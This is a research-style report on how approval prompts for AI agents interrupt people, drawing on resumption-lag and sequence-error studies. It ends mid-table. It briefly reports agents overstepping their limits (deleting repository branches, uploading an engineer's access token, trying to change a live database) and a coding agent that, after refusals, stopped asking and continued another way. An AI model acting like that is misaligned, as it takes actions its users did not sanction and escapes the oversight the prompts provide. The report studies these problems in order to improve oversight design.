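# Interruption length and timing in human approval prompts for AI agents

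## Approval prompts as interruptions, and how their cost is measured

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action. The prompt is a safety measure, but it is also an interruption, because the person is often busy with something else. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied interruptions since well before agents existed. Designers can learn a good deal from this work about making prompts less disruptive, but they cannot simply apply it, because prompts also have to stop harmful actions.

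### What an agent does, and what it asks

An agent works in a loop between receiving a request and returning a result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases for Claude Code, the company's coding agent: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a developer asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *When Should Users Check?* that long tasks often span 30 steps and run for 10 to 30 minutes, and any of those steps may trigger an approval prompt.

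Suppose the agent wants to run a project's tests with the shell command "npm test" (a shell command is a typed instruction to the computer). In the prompt that Anthropic reproduces in its documentation, the developer sees a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself and a line stating that it requires approval. Four answers follow:

- Yes, which runs the command once.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form. This saves an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking, and the rule also covers future sessions in the same code repository.
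- Yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model reviews actions.
- No. If the developer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on. Without a comment, the agent stops.

The prompt is about this command, but two of the answers also determine what happens to later commands, so the developer has more than one decision to make.

Everyday tasks produce similar requests. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that operates a web browser on a remote computer and asks for confirmation in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The agent still asks for this confirmation if the person has already given it permission to visit the website. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that aims to ask for review before it sends a message, but may hand the final step of a financial transaction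 over to the person.

These prompts guard mostly against mundane harms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from an internal log. The agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user had not intended. A person answering a prompt therefore has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether it is what they asked for. The second judgement depends on remembering the request, which is harder after half an hour of other work.

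How often people see approval prompts varies by product and setting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that four of five commercial agents tried in May and June 2026 relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. By contrast, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

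### Approval before an action and checks after it

An approval prompt comes before an action, while a checkpoint is a planned stop at which a person checks what the agent has already done. Claude Code supports both. In its Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits and shell commands. In another mode, it edits files in the working directory freely, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. In a third mode, the agent writes a plan and waits for the developer to accept it before editing anything. The developer still gives approval in advance, but for a description of many actions rather than for each exact command.

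The two differ in when the person can act on a mistake. Refusing an action prevents it, whereas at a checkpoint the error has already happened and the person has to deal with it. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and saw them repeatedly check whether the work was right, diagnose where it had gone wrong, correct that step and have the agent redo what followed. Correcting errors afterwards is tolerable for a spreadsheet or for code with a saved history, but it does little for an email that has reached the wrong person.

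In practice, people combine different ways of overseeing agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Respondents could choose several answers. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes, 30.8% said they review changes step by step, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

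### One interruption, from notice to recovery

Couffe and Michael (2017), in *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, define an interruption by four criteria: a person temporarily suspends the primary task they were doing; they intend to return to it and complete it; an event, expected or not, introduces a new task; and that event comes from outside or from the person's own thoughts. An approval prompt that reaches someone in the middle of other work meets all four.

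Trafton and Monk's *Task Interruptions* lays out an interruption on a timeline. For example, a developer might be writing a design document while an agent works in another window. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A notice appears: the agent needs an answer | |
| 4 s | The developer finishes the sentence and turns to the prompt | Interruption lag, 4 s |
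| 16 s | The developer answers and is free to go back | Interruption length, 12 s |
| 21 s | The developer types the next word of the document | Resumption lag, 5 s |
| Later | Writing reaches its earlier pace | Recovery |

People can prepare during the interruption lag, the short time between noticing an interruption and turning to it. Trafton and Monk report an experiment in which participants who had the chance to use this time to rehearse what they would do next resumed more easily. Agents that pause until someone answers could allow this preparation, because the person can choose when to turn to the prompt.

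The resumption lag is the time from the end of the interruption to the first action back on the primary task. In those seconds the developer has to recall what they were doing and work out the next step, which is easier if the half-written paragraph is still on the screen. Recovery may continue after the first action, and researchers can track it by measuring the time between subsequent actions.

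### Measuring the disruption

Resumption lag is the most direct measure of how hard it is to return to a task after an interruption, and later sections rely on it heavily. But it covers only the time up to the first action, so a developer who resumes quickly in the wrong place gets a good score, as does one who resumes promptly and then works slowly for a minute. The lag can also overstate the disruption when the work is simple. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which people copied odd numbers out of a list. After an interruption, their first step was slow, but they were faster on later steps than people who had not been interrupted. Some tasks yield no lag because people do not always go back to them. In one workplace study that Trafton and Monk cite, workers resumed about 77% of interrupted tasks on the same day.

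Counting sequence errors reveals some of the effects that the lag misses. A person makes a sequence error by resuming a procedure at the wrong step, either skipping a step or repeating one. They may believe they completed a step they were only about to start. These errors can matter far more than lost seconds. Trafton and Monk note that investigators have blamed interrupted pre-flight checklists for several aircraft crashes. The measure only works for tasks whose steps have a fixed order, such as configuring a server. A developer interrupted while drafting an argument has no single correct next step to miss, and may just write a worse paragraph.

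Total task time is the time a person needs to finish the primary task. Researchers usually subtract the interruption, so that a 12-second prompt does not count as 12 seconds of disruption. Couffe and Michael call the remainder time on task. It includes slow recovery, so it is closer to what an employer or user cares about. But the effect of a few short interruptions can be too small to detect among the ordinary differences between people and tasks. Trafton and Monk give this as one reason early studies found no effect of interruption length. People may also compensate by working faster after they return, in which case the total reflects neither the delay nor the extra effort.

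Subtracting the time spent answering approval prompts can understate how much they take from users, who lose that time whatever the effect on their other work. Prompts also need to be timed as well as counted, because fewer prompts don't necessarily take less time overall. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which letting people set rules in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. The total time people spent intervening, including the time to set up the rules, was not reliably lower.

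None of these measures includes annoyance, which researchers assess with questionnaires. Annoyance matters here because an irritated user can often switch the prompts off. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner described reading and answering each request as exhausting, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

### Measuring the check

The second outcome is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer refuses. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action separately approved 40.3% of these seven, a catch rate of just under 60%.

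A catch rate means little on its own, because a person who refuses everything scores 100%. Yan therefore also recorded how many of the required actions went through. Anthropic uses an equivalent pair of figures for its automated reviewer. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through (one minus the catch rate), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

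Other gaps are harder to close. The figure counts a deleted draft the same as a deleted archive unless the researcher adds a measure of severity. It also depends on what the researcher considers harmful, and some of Yan's participants may have been content with an action they had never requested. Another gap involves actions that are harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a permitted action can complete a sequence the user has forbidden. An agent might have permission to export a customer list and to email attachments, even though its user has forbidden sending customer data to outsiders. A reviewer could judge each step correctly on its own and still let the agent email the list to an outsider.

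A refusal may not stop the agent. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that a coding agent, after several refusals, stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the original boundary. A count of refused actions would record those refusals as successes.

Catch rates are rarely available outside experiments, because logs record which requests people approved but not which were harmful. Anthropic reports a 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code, which could mean that users approve requests carelessly, or that they review them carefully and the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

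### Why a quick answer may be a failure

Most interruption research treats the interrupting task as having no value of its own. In one experiment that Trafton and Monk review, people reading texts occasionally had to stop to verify multiplications. The researchers wanted to know how well the readers remembered the text, and used the multiplications only to interrupt them. If interruptions have no value, it makes sense to avoid them, and Trafton and Monk recommend minimising them, turning off email alerts, and switching off any "intelligent" agents that interrupt.

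An approval prompt interrupts developers so that they can check the agent's command. A developer who presses Yes within a second barely leaves their other work, so they will do well on every measure of disruption, even if they never read the command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how carefully people read.

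Response time alone does not show how carefully someone checked a request. Someone who has just asked for the tests to run needs only a glance at "npm test", while someone who takes a long time may be looking at something else. A study has to report both response time and catch rate to show whether a design saves time without weakening the check.

### Three situations in which a prompt arrives

The effect of a prompt also depends heavily on what the person is doing when it arrives. Some people are watching the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they stay involved while it works, and interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. For a person who is only watching, the prompt suspends no separate task, so Couffe and Michael's definition fits poorly and there is little resumption lag to measure. The context is also fresh, which ought to help the person decide. But having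 to watch is itself a burden. Zhou and colleagues had eight participants use Manus, Browser Use and OpenAI's since-withdrawn *ChatGPT agent*, and found that the interfaces left people in a passive "wait state", unsure when to check and likely to miss an error if they looked away.

Other users are working on something else when the prompt arrives. Researchers built the interruption timeline for this case, and their findings transfer most directly to it. For example, OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses when it needs confirmation. Every measure of disruption applies to these users, and their decisions may also suffer because they have not followed the steps that led to the prompt. The agent sits idle until they answer, so waiting for a convenient moment protects their own work but delays the agent's result. None of the standard measures includes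 that delay.

A third group supervises several agents at once. Gemini in Chrome can run more than one task at a time and shows a notice when one needs attention. Coding agents can also start sub-agents that work in parallel, and one interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that it is impossible to perceive what these are really doing. A prompt from one agent can therefore interrupt a safety check by arriving while the person is still reading a prompt from another. If the person then returns to the first prompt mistakenly believing they have already read it, they make what an interruption researcher would record as a sequence error, and they may let a harmful action through.

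## How the length and difficulty of a prompt affect the return to work

The resumption lag comes largely from having to remember what one was about to do. A developer who leaves a half-written test to answer an approval prompt has an intention in mind, perhaps "now add a case for the empty list", and must recall it a few seconds later. How the prompt's length and difficulty affect the lag depends on what happens to that intention while the developer answers.

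### How people remember a suspended goal

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) proposed the model behind most of the experiments in this section. A goal, in this model, is a mental representation of an intention to finish a task, bring about some state of the world, or take an action. Altmann and Trafton treated goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with one another. Earlier theories often assumed instead that the mind keeps goals in a stack, with the newest on top. In those theories, finishing the top goal would expose the one beneath it intact, so an interruption of any length would leave the earlier task ready to resume.

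In their model every goal has a level of activation. When a person asks themselves what they were doing, memory supplies whichever goal is most active at that moment. The activation of a goal is

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal since forming it, and T is the time since they formed it. Activation climbs while someone keeps thinking about the goal, because n grows fast. It falls once they stop, because T keeps growing and n does not.

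For the developer with the half-written test, the model runs as follows (the figures are a worked example):

1. **Strengthening.** The developer forms the goal and concentrates on it. The model allows about one retrieval every tenth of a second, so a second and a half of attention gives n = 15.
2. **Decay.** The prompt takes over the developer's attention and n stays at 15. Activation falls by 0.55 in the first 3 seconds, by 0.59 over the next 10, and by 0.71 over the 45 after that. The first three seconds do almost as much damage as the following ten.
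3. **Rehearsal.** If the prompt leaves some attention free, the developer can think of the test again, and each retrieval adds to n. Five retrievals would raise activation by 0.29, about half of what the first three seconds took away.
4. **Retrieval.** Back at the test, the old goal competes with newer ones, such as "check which folder this command deletes". A goal that newer ones have overtaken needs a cue, for example the unfinished line on the screen. The cue works only if the developer had already linked it to the goal before turning away, which is one reason why advance warning of an interruption helps.

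Activation also fluctuates randomly, so the wrong goal is sometimes more active than the right one even when it is weaker on average. The model therefore predicts that after an interruption, the right goal may come back slowly, which lengthens the resumption lag, or a wrong goal may come back instead, which can produce a sequence error.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and have to set some goals aside while they deal with others. Nobody interrupted the players, so the model's implications for prompts were still predictions. If the model is right, longer interruptions should slow the return to work, but each extra second should add less delay than the one before. A demanding interruption should also do more harm than an easy one of the same length if it stops people from rehearsing.

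### How much a longer interruption slows the return

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments that tested both predictions. The primary task was to program a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to set a start time, end time, day and channel. After a few seconds the recorder vanished, and participants had to keep the mouse pointer on an aeroplane symbol that moved erratically across the other half of the screen until the recorder came back.

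In the first experiment, twelve students were interrupted for 3, 8 or 13 seconds, and their resumption lag averaged 1.55 seconds. They took 0.95 seconds between clicks in trials without interruptions, so an interruption added about 0.6 seconds. The lag grew by roughly 31 milliseconds for each extra second of interruption.

The second experiment added interruptions of 23, 38 and 58 seconds, with results from 11 students. This curve fits the averages closely:

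resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × log(x)

Here x is the interruption length in seconds. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but it must be e. Between 3 and 13 seconds, the natural logarithm gives a rise of about 28 milliseconds per second of interruption, close to the measured 33, whereas base 10 would give only 12.

| Interruption length | Resumption lag from the curve | Added lag compared with 3 s | Resumptions at the wrong step |
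|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.24 s | | 2% |
| 8 s | 1.43 s | 0.19 s | 6% |
| 13 s | 1.52 s | 0.28 s | 5% |
| 23 s | 1.63 s | 0.39 s | 9% |
| 38 s | 1.72 s | 0.48 s | 10% |
| 58 s | 1.80 s | 0.56 s | 10% |

Each doubling of an interruption's length adds about 0.13 seconds to the time it takes to resume work. That increase is noticeable between 3 and 6 seconds but hardly matters between 30 and 60. Monk and colleagues found no reliable difference between 38 and 58 seconds, and concluded that the effect of length largely levels off at around 15 to 25 seconds. A logarithmic curve never levels off completely, so this range is a judgement about when the increase becomes too small to matter. The data cover only interruptions of up to one minute.

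The last column of the table shows errors, which Monk and colleagues counted when a person's first click broke from their usual order for setting the recorder. Errors rose about fivefold between the shortest and longest interruptions, while the lag rose by less than half. The first experiment showed no reliable difference in errors, but it tested only the shorter interruptions.

Between interruptions, participants in the first experiment clicked about every 0.5 seconds, nearly twice as fast as in uninterrupted trials. They may have been hurrying to make up time, or working ahead while they could. Measured against that faster pace, each interruption added about a second, rather than 0.6 seconds.

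### Reading time outweighs the added lag

These numbers allow a rough test of the common design idea that an approval prompt should be as short as possible so that people can get back to work easily. Suppose one version of a prompt shows only a command and takes 3 seconds to answer, while another also explains what the command will change and takes 13 seconds. The longer version adds 10 seconds of reading and, on the curve from the video-recorder task, 0.28 seconds of resumption lag. A developer who answers fifty of the longer prompts in a day would spend more than eight extra minutes reading them and 14 extra seconds getting back to work.

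The recorder task may understate the lag. After each interruption, the pointer returned to its old position and the active button was still highlighted, so participants could often see what came next. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, used a task that depends more on a plan. Twenty students planned for at least eight seconds, then rearranged coloured disks on three pegs to match a picture. In some trials, a mood questionnaire appeared after the third move for either 6 or 18 seconds.

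The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption, and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. Tripling the length added about 1.2 seconds, whereas Monk and colleagues' curve would predict 0.2. Writing, debugging and analysis probably resemble the disk puzzle more than the recorder, because the next step often exists only in the person's head. But even in the puzzle, the extra 12 seconds of interruption increased resumption time by only about a tenth of that amount.

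The reason to shorten a prompt is therefore to save reading time, which does matter. Cutting a prompt from 13 seconds to 8 saves five seconds of reading but, on the recorder curve, less than a tenth of a second in the return to work. That faster return is a poor reason to leave out text that would help someone notice a harmful action. These experiments can't show whether such text would help, because their questionnaires and tracking tasks contained nothing harmful to catch.

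### Short interruptions can still cost people their place

A prompt's length adds little to the disruption it causes, but even a prompt that takes one click can disrupt work. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), which measured errors in a task designed to produce them.

The task has seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL, which participants do in that order. Each screen shows a letter and a digit with various features, and each step asks a different question about them. At step U, the participant decides whether one of the characters is underlined or in italics. At step N, they decide whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at step R, whether a character is red or yellow. After L, the sequence starts again. Participants could do any of the seven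 steps on any screen, so they have to remember the last step they did to know which comes next. Each possible answer belongs to only one step, so the researchers can tell when someone has lost their place.

About every six steps, participants were interrupted and had to type a few characters and press Return. The interruption lasted 4.4 seconds on average for the 200 students who typed four characters, and 2.8 seconds for another 100 who typed two.

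| Interruption length | Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | Sequence errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 s | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 s | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The 4.4-second interruptions tripled the rate of sequence errors, and the 2.8-second interruptions doubled it. Response times changed little. The first step after a 4.4-second interruption took 3.04 seconds instead of the usual 2.73, and there was no reliable slowing after a 2.8-second interruption. Measuring only resumption lag would therefore have missed the harm from the shorter interruptions.

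When participants chose the correct step after an interruption, they answered its question as accurately as at other times. They had lost only their place in the sequence. After the 4.4-second interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip the next one. Repeating a step in a real procedure can be serious, for example if someone pays an invoice or runs a database change twice.

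Altmann and colleagues point out that decay alone cannot explain the result. A 2.8-second interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so the memory had no more time than usual to fade. They suggest that the step a person is working on normally primes the next one, and that a different task cuts off this priming by drawing attention elsewhere. Many other steps remain active in memory, so one of them can come to mind as quickly as the right one. That would explain why people resumed promptly but in the wrong place.

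*Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance* (Altmann and Trafton, 2015) found that empty one-second pauses instead made people better at keeping their place in a task. The screen went blank at random points between steps while 150 people did the UNRAVEL task. Altmann and Trafton attribute the improvement to the last step staying in mind during the pause while older steps fade, which makes them easier to tell apart. If this applies to agents, a one-second wait while a prompt loads is unlikely to make someone lose their place. Reading the prompt and deciding how to respond are more likely to do so.

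Pauses still slow people down. In *Very Brief Interruptions Result in Resumption Cost* (2004), Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton blanked the screen every five seconds while 12 students programmed the simulated recorder. The next click took 0.71 seconds without an interruption, 0.97 seconds after a quarter-second blank, and 1.12 seconds after a five-second blank. The quarter-second blank added more than half as much delay as the five-second one, which also suggests that much of the delay comes from being interrupted at all.

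A one-click approval carries a small risk of a sequence error for anyone in the middle of an ordered procedure. At the laboratory rates, 2.8-second interruptions would cause about one additional error per 43 interruptions, and 4.4-second interruptions about one per 25. The rates would probably be lower in most real work, because the UNRAVEL task deliberately hides every sign of the person's place in the sequence, whereas someone configuring a server can usually scroll up to the last command. Participants in the study by Monk and colleagues had such visible signs, and interruptions affected them partly by slowing them down, perhaps because they used the extra time to work out where they were.

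Longer interruptions make people more likely to lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick varied the length of interruptions in *Effects of Interruption Length on Procedural Errors* (2017) and found that it affected sequence errors but not mistakes in carrying out a correct step. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports that participants in another procedural task made sequence errors 22.3% of the time after long interruptions and 6.8% of the time after short ones. Having an acronym for the steps did not change this. When steps must be done in order, these errors are a better argument for brief prompts than the resumption lag is.

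### Why some studies found no effect of length

In *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (1989), for many years the standard reference on the subject, Gillie and Broadbent concluded that an interruption's length alone was not the critical factor in how disruptive it was. People in their experiments played a computer game in which they had to find and pick up objects from a memorised list. Simple arithmetic problems interrupted them for 30 seconds in one experiment and 2.75 minutes in another, and neither interruption made their later play measurably worse.

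Monk and colleagues give two reasons why Gillie and Broadbent could have missed an effect. Gillie and Broadbent compared overall performance before and after the interruption, so a delay of a second or so could easily go unnoticed. Both of their interruptions were also long enough for most of the forgetting to have happened already. If the curve from the recorder task held beyond one minute, which nobody has shown, the lags after interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes would differ by only about 0.3 seconds.

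This explains why the two long interruptions looked alike, but not fully why neither did any visible harm. The rest of the explanation has to come from the measure used. It may also matter that the arithmetic was simple enough to leave the players free to think about their list.

Other null results are harder to dismiss. Monk and colleagues cite an experiment in which interruptions of 10 and 20 seconds had the same effect on whether people remembered to carry out an intention after a delay. The model still predicts a difference between those lengths, although the researchers counted remembered intentions rather than measuring the time to resume. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) did measure the delay in resuming, which was about half a second. It varied with the point in the task at which the interruption came, but did not depend reliably on the interruption's length.

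Interruption length does have an effect in some tasks closer to office work. Hodgetts and Jones describe a reading study in which people took longer to read the first sentence after a 30-second interruption than after a 10-second one. They also describe a text-editing study in which two-minute interruptions disrupted people more than 30-second ones, a result the recorder curve gives little reason to expect.

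The evidence suggests that longer interruptions modestly slow the return to work. The effect is clearest below about 20 seconds and varies considerably between tasks. Its cause is less certain. Monk and colleagues grant that interference from other goals may cause part of the effect they attribute to decay, and *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023) considers whether people actively inhibit a goal when they suspend it. This dispute matters little for prompt design, since the measured delays are the same whatever the cause.

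### A difficult prompt costs more than a long one

Gillie and Broadbent found that their players did markedly worse at the game when the arithmetic problems came in code and they first had to translate letters into digits. Later experiments have separated difficulty from length more cleanly.

In the third experiment by Monk and colleagues, 36 students were interrupted for 3, 8 and 13 seconds while programming the recorder. During the interruptions, one group saw a blank screen and a second group tracked the aeroplane. A third group heard a new letter every 1.6 seconds and had to decide whether it came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. This version of the n-back task occupies working memory because people have to hold one letter in mind while judging the next. People who tried the task before the experiment said they could not think about the recorder while doing it.

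| Interruption | Average resumption lag | Added lag per extra second | Resumptions at the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 11 ms | 2% |
| Tracking | 1.61 s | 13 ms | 1% |
| Letters (n-back) | 1.79 s | 39 ms | 6% |

Lengthening an interruption delays the return to work more when the interruption is also difficult. Ten more seconds added about 0.1 seconds to the lag with a blank screen and about 0.4 seconds with letters. The blank-screen group had nothing to do except remember the recorder, yet their lag still grew a little, so rehearsal does not seem to stop forgetting entirely. The tracking result is less dependable, because the same task had produced a slope of more than 30 milliseconds in the first two experiments.

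Hodgetts and Jones found much larger differences in the disk puzzle. In their last experiment, every interruption lasted 9 seconds, and the picture of the target arrangement was no longer on the screen, so 27 students had to continue from memory. Their next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after a series of easy sums such as 2 + 3, and 6.8 after one hard sum such as 27 + 38. The interruption therefore added between 0.8 and 4.8 seconds, depending on what people did during it. In the same laboratory, tripling the length from 6 to 18 seconds had added only 1.2 seconds.

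Four easy sums disrupted the puzzle less than one hard sum, even though they gave people more separate things to do. The amount of working memory each item occupies seems to matter more than the number of items. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a demanding task uses the limited attention that would otherwise keep the suspended goal accessible.

An approval prompt can therefore be short and still very disruptive. The command "tar -xzf backup.tgz -C / --overwrite" fits on one line, but a reader has to decode it before they can judge it, much as Gillie and Broadbent's players had to decode letters. A second line saying that the command unpacks a backup over the system's own files would take a few more seconds to read but spare the reader the decoding. Given the evidence above, the reader could well return to work sooner after the longer prompt. No experiment in this group used real permission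 requests, so this is an inference.

Some requests are demanding because the decision is hard, and a prompt that made them feel easy would protect the primary task but lower the catch rate. A plain description also helps only if it is accurate. If the agent wrote an inaccurate description, a reader who relies on it may approve a command they would otherwise have refused.

An unfinished task can also make the interrupting task harder. In another of Hodgetts and Jones's experiments, 24 students did sums either halfway through a disk puzzle or between two puzzles. They took reliably longer over the same kind of sum halfway through a puzzle, when they had an unfinished plan to remember. They also got more of the hard sums wrong (10 of 48, compared with 4 of 48), though this difference could be due to chance. A person trying to remember their own work may have less attention left for the agent's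 request.

### From the laboratory to the office

Nearly all of these participants were students working on unfamiliar tasks that someone else had chosen. Professionals know their work far better, which may make them more vulnerable to interruptions in one respect. PsyPost describes a study in which 224 people did a procedural task with interruptions in two sessions on separate days. Erik Altmann, who ran it with Zach Hambrick, argues that a practised nurse who gives medication quickly may remember their place less accurately than a slower colleague, other things being equal. Altmann adds that experts have probably also found ways of keeping their place, so skill is only a possible risk factor.

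Many of the experiments also interrupted people very often. The recorder vanished every few seconds, and interruptions to the UNRAVEL task came about three times a minute. The disk puzzle was closer to ordinary work, with eight interruptions in about half an hour. People may be less prepared for a prompt that arrives once an hour. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (2026), people made fewer sequence errors when interruptions came more often.

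People take a few seconds at most to resume a task in laboratory experiments, but minutes in field studies. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer use of 27 people over two weeks for *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007). When an email or message alert drew people away, they spent nearly ten minutes on average on the diversion, then another ten to fifteen before they returned to focused work on the original task. More than a quarter of the suspended tasks stayed suspended for over two hours.

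*Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analyzed recordings of about 10,000 programming sessions. Programmers started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about a tenth of the sessions. In most sessions, they looked through other parts of the code first.

Part of the difference comes from what people do after an alert. In the laboratory, the original task reappears automatically when the interruption ends. In an office, people have to return to it themselves, and Iqbal and Horvitz found that they often went on to applications other than the one that had alerted them. For example, someone may answer a message in thirty seconds and then read a web page it mentioned. Most of the minutes before people return to the task are spent on further interruptions that they have added themselves.

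Programmers also need longer to recall the work itself. A participant programming the video recorder only has to remember one click, but a programmer looking for a bug has to remember which functions they have ruled out, what they now suspect, and why, which takes more than a second and a half. Reading through the code gives them cues, and they probably spend much of the delay before their first edit doing this.

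The field figures also differ from resumption lag as this report defines it. A programmer who opens the right file and starts reading has already resumed, perhaps after only a few seconds. The first edit comes later, as it would on an uninterrupted day, because programmers read a great deal of code before changing it. Neither field study could compare the same person at the same moment with and without an interruption, and some people may have followed an alert because they were ready for a break anyway. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the full ten or twenty-five minutes to an alert, let alone to an approval prompt.

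Which set of figures applies to a prompt depends mostly on what the person has to do to answer it. If the prompt appears beside their work and contains what they need, they can answer in ten or fifteen seconds and go straight back, much as in the experiments. They then resume after a lag of about a second, with some risk of losing their place. If they have to open the agent's log, look up what a command does and compare two versions of a file, they leave their task for several minutes and may get distracted by their inbox on the way. Adding two lines of explanation to the prompt takes a few extra seconds to read, which is worthwhile if it spares them that search.

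## Whether the prompt concerns the work it interrupts

A developer editing a configuration file may get an approval prompt about that file, or one from an agent that has spent half an hour on a different project. Most people would expect the prompt about the file to disturb them less. Experiments only partly support the view of workers in a field study, cited in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), who described interruptions about their current task as beneficial and all others as disruptive.

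### How a related interruption could help or harm

In the memory-for-goals model, a suspended intention fades unless the person thinks of it again. A related interruption could bring it back to mind. Suppose a developer is about to set a network timeout to 60 seconds when an agent asks to edit the network settings in the same file. Reading the request may remind them of the timeout, so that they return to it sooner.

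The same model also predicts that a related prompt can cause harm, because memories compete and similar ones are easy to confuse. If the agent requests approval to set a different network value to 30, the developer may return to work and type 30 for the timeout.

Studies differ on which effect is stronger, partly because researchers have used "related" to mean different things. A related interruption may share a topic with the work, use the same materials and operations, or remind the person of the exact step they were on. Fluegel (2020) argues in *The Effects of Interruption Relevance and Complexity on Primary Task Resumption* that mixing up these meanings explains many of the conflicting results.

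### A shared topic makes little difference

Mark and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human-resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. Nobody disturbed them during one set, but during the other two a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. In one of these sets, the supervisor asked about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the supervisor asked about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

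| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People took about the same time, made about as many errors and felt about as stressed whether the interrupting questions were related to their task or not. They rated their mental workload highest with the unrelated questions, but not reliably higher than with the related ones.

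Interruptions of either kind made people finish about 10% sooner. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time work faster and write less, and become more stressed as a result. Shorter emails can explain only part of the gain, since when the questions were related to the work, people wrote emails that were 7% shorter but finished 11% sooner. The experiment did not measure resumption lag, so people may have been slow to resume the task and then made up the time by working faster.

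By contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Marsh, 2010) reports that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress. The speed-up may therefore depend on the task. People can save time on an email by writing less, but a developer still has to complete the whole bug fix.

The related questions had the same subject as the emails but served a different purpose. For example, knowing how many people are in the department does not help anyone answer a question about internships. Many approval prompts relate to a person's work in the same way, such as when an agent is fixing a different bug in the same code repository. On this evidence, there is no reason to expect a shared repository to make it easier to return to work after a prompt.

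### A reminder of one's place speeds the return

Related interruptions seem less disruptive when they bear on what the person was about to do. Fluegel describes an experiment by Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz (2000), who sent messages to people searching the web for specified content. People took longer to read messages that only concerned the web page they were viewing than messages that helped with the search, and they took longer to resume searching afterward.

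Fluegel also describes a study in which Gould and colleagues (2013) interrupted people who were entering medical data. Some questions were about the person's progress, such as which subtask they had just completed. Others were about a subtask's label, which people could identify without thinking about where they were in the task. People resumed sooner after the questions about their progress.

Fluegel's own experiment separated the effect of reminders from that of similarity alone. Thirty-six students copied values such as oxygen from patient charts into a database. Each student had 27 interruptions of 18 seconds. In the hardest ones, they watched a stream of digits and said whether each matched the digit two places earlier. In easier ones, they compared each digit with the one just before it, and the easiest had no digits. The words that flashed up throughout were the name of the field the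 student had been filling in, the names of other fields on the form, or words about cars. When the students returned, the program had erased their entries and moved the pointer to a corner of the screen, so they had to find their place largely from memory.

| Words shown during the interruption | Average resumption lag | Mental demand (scale of 1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own field | 4.04 s | 8.9 |
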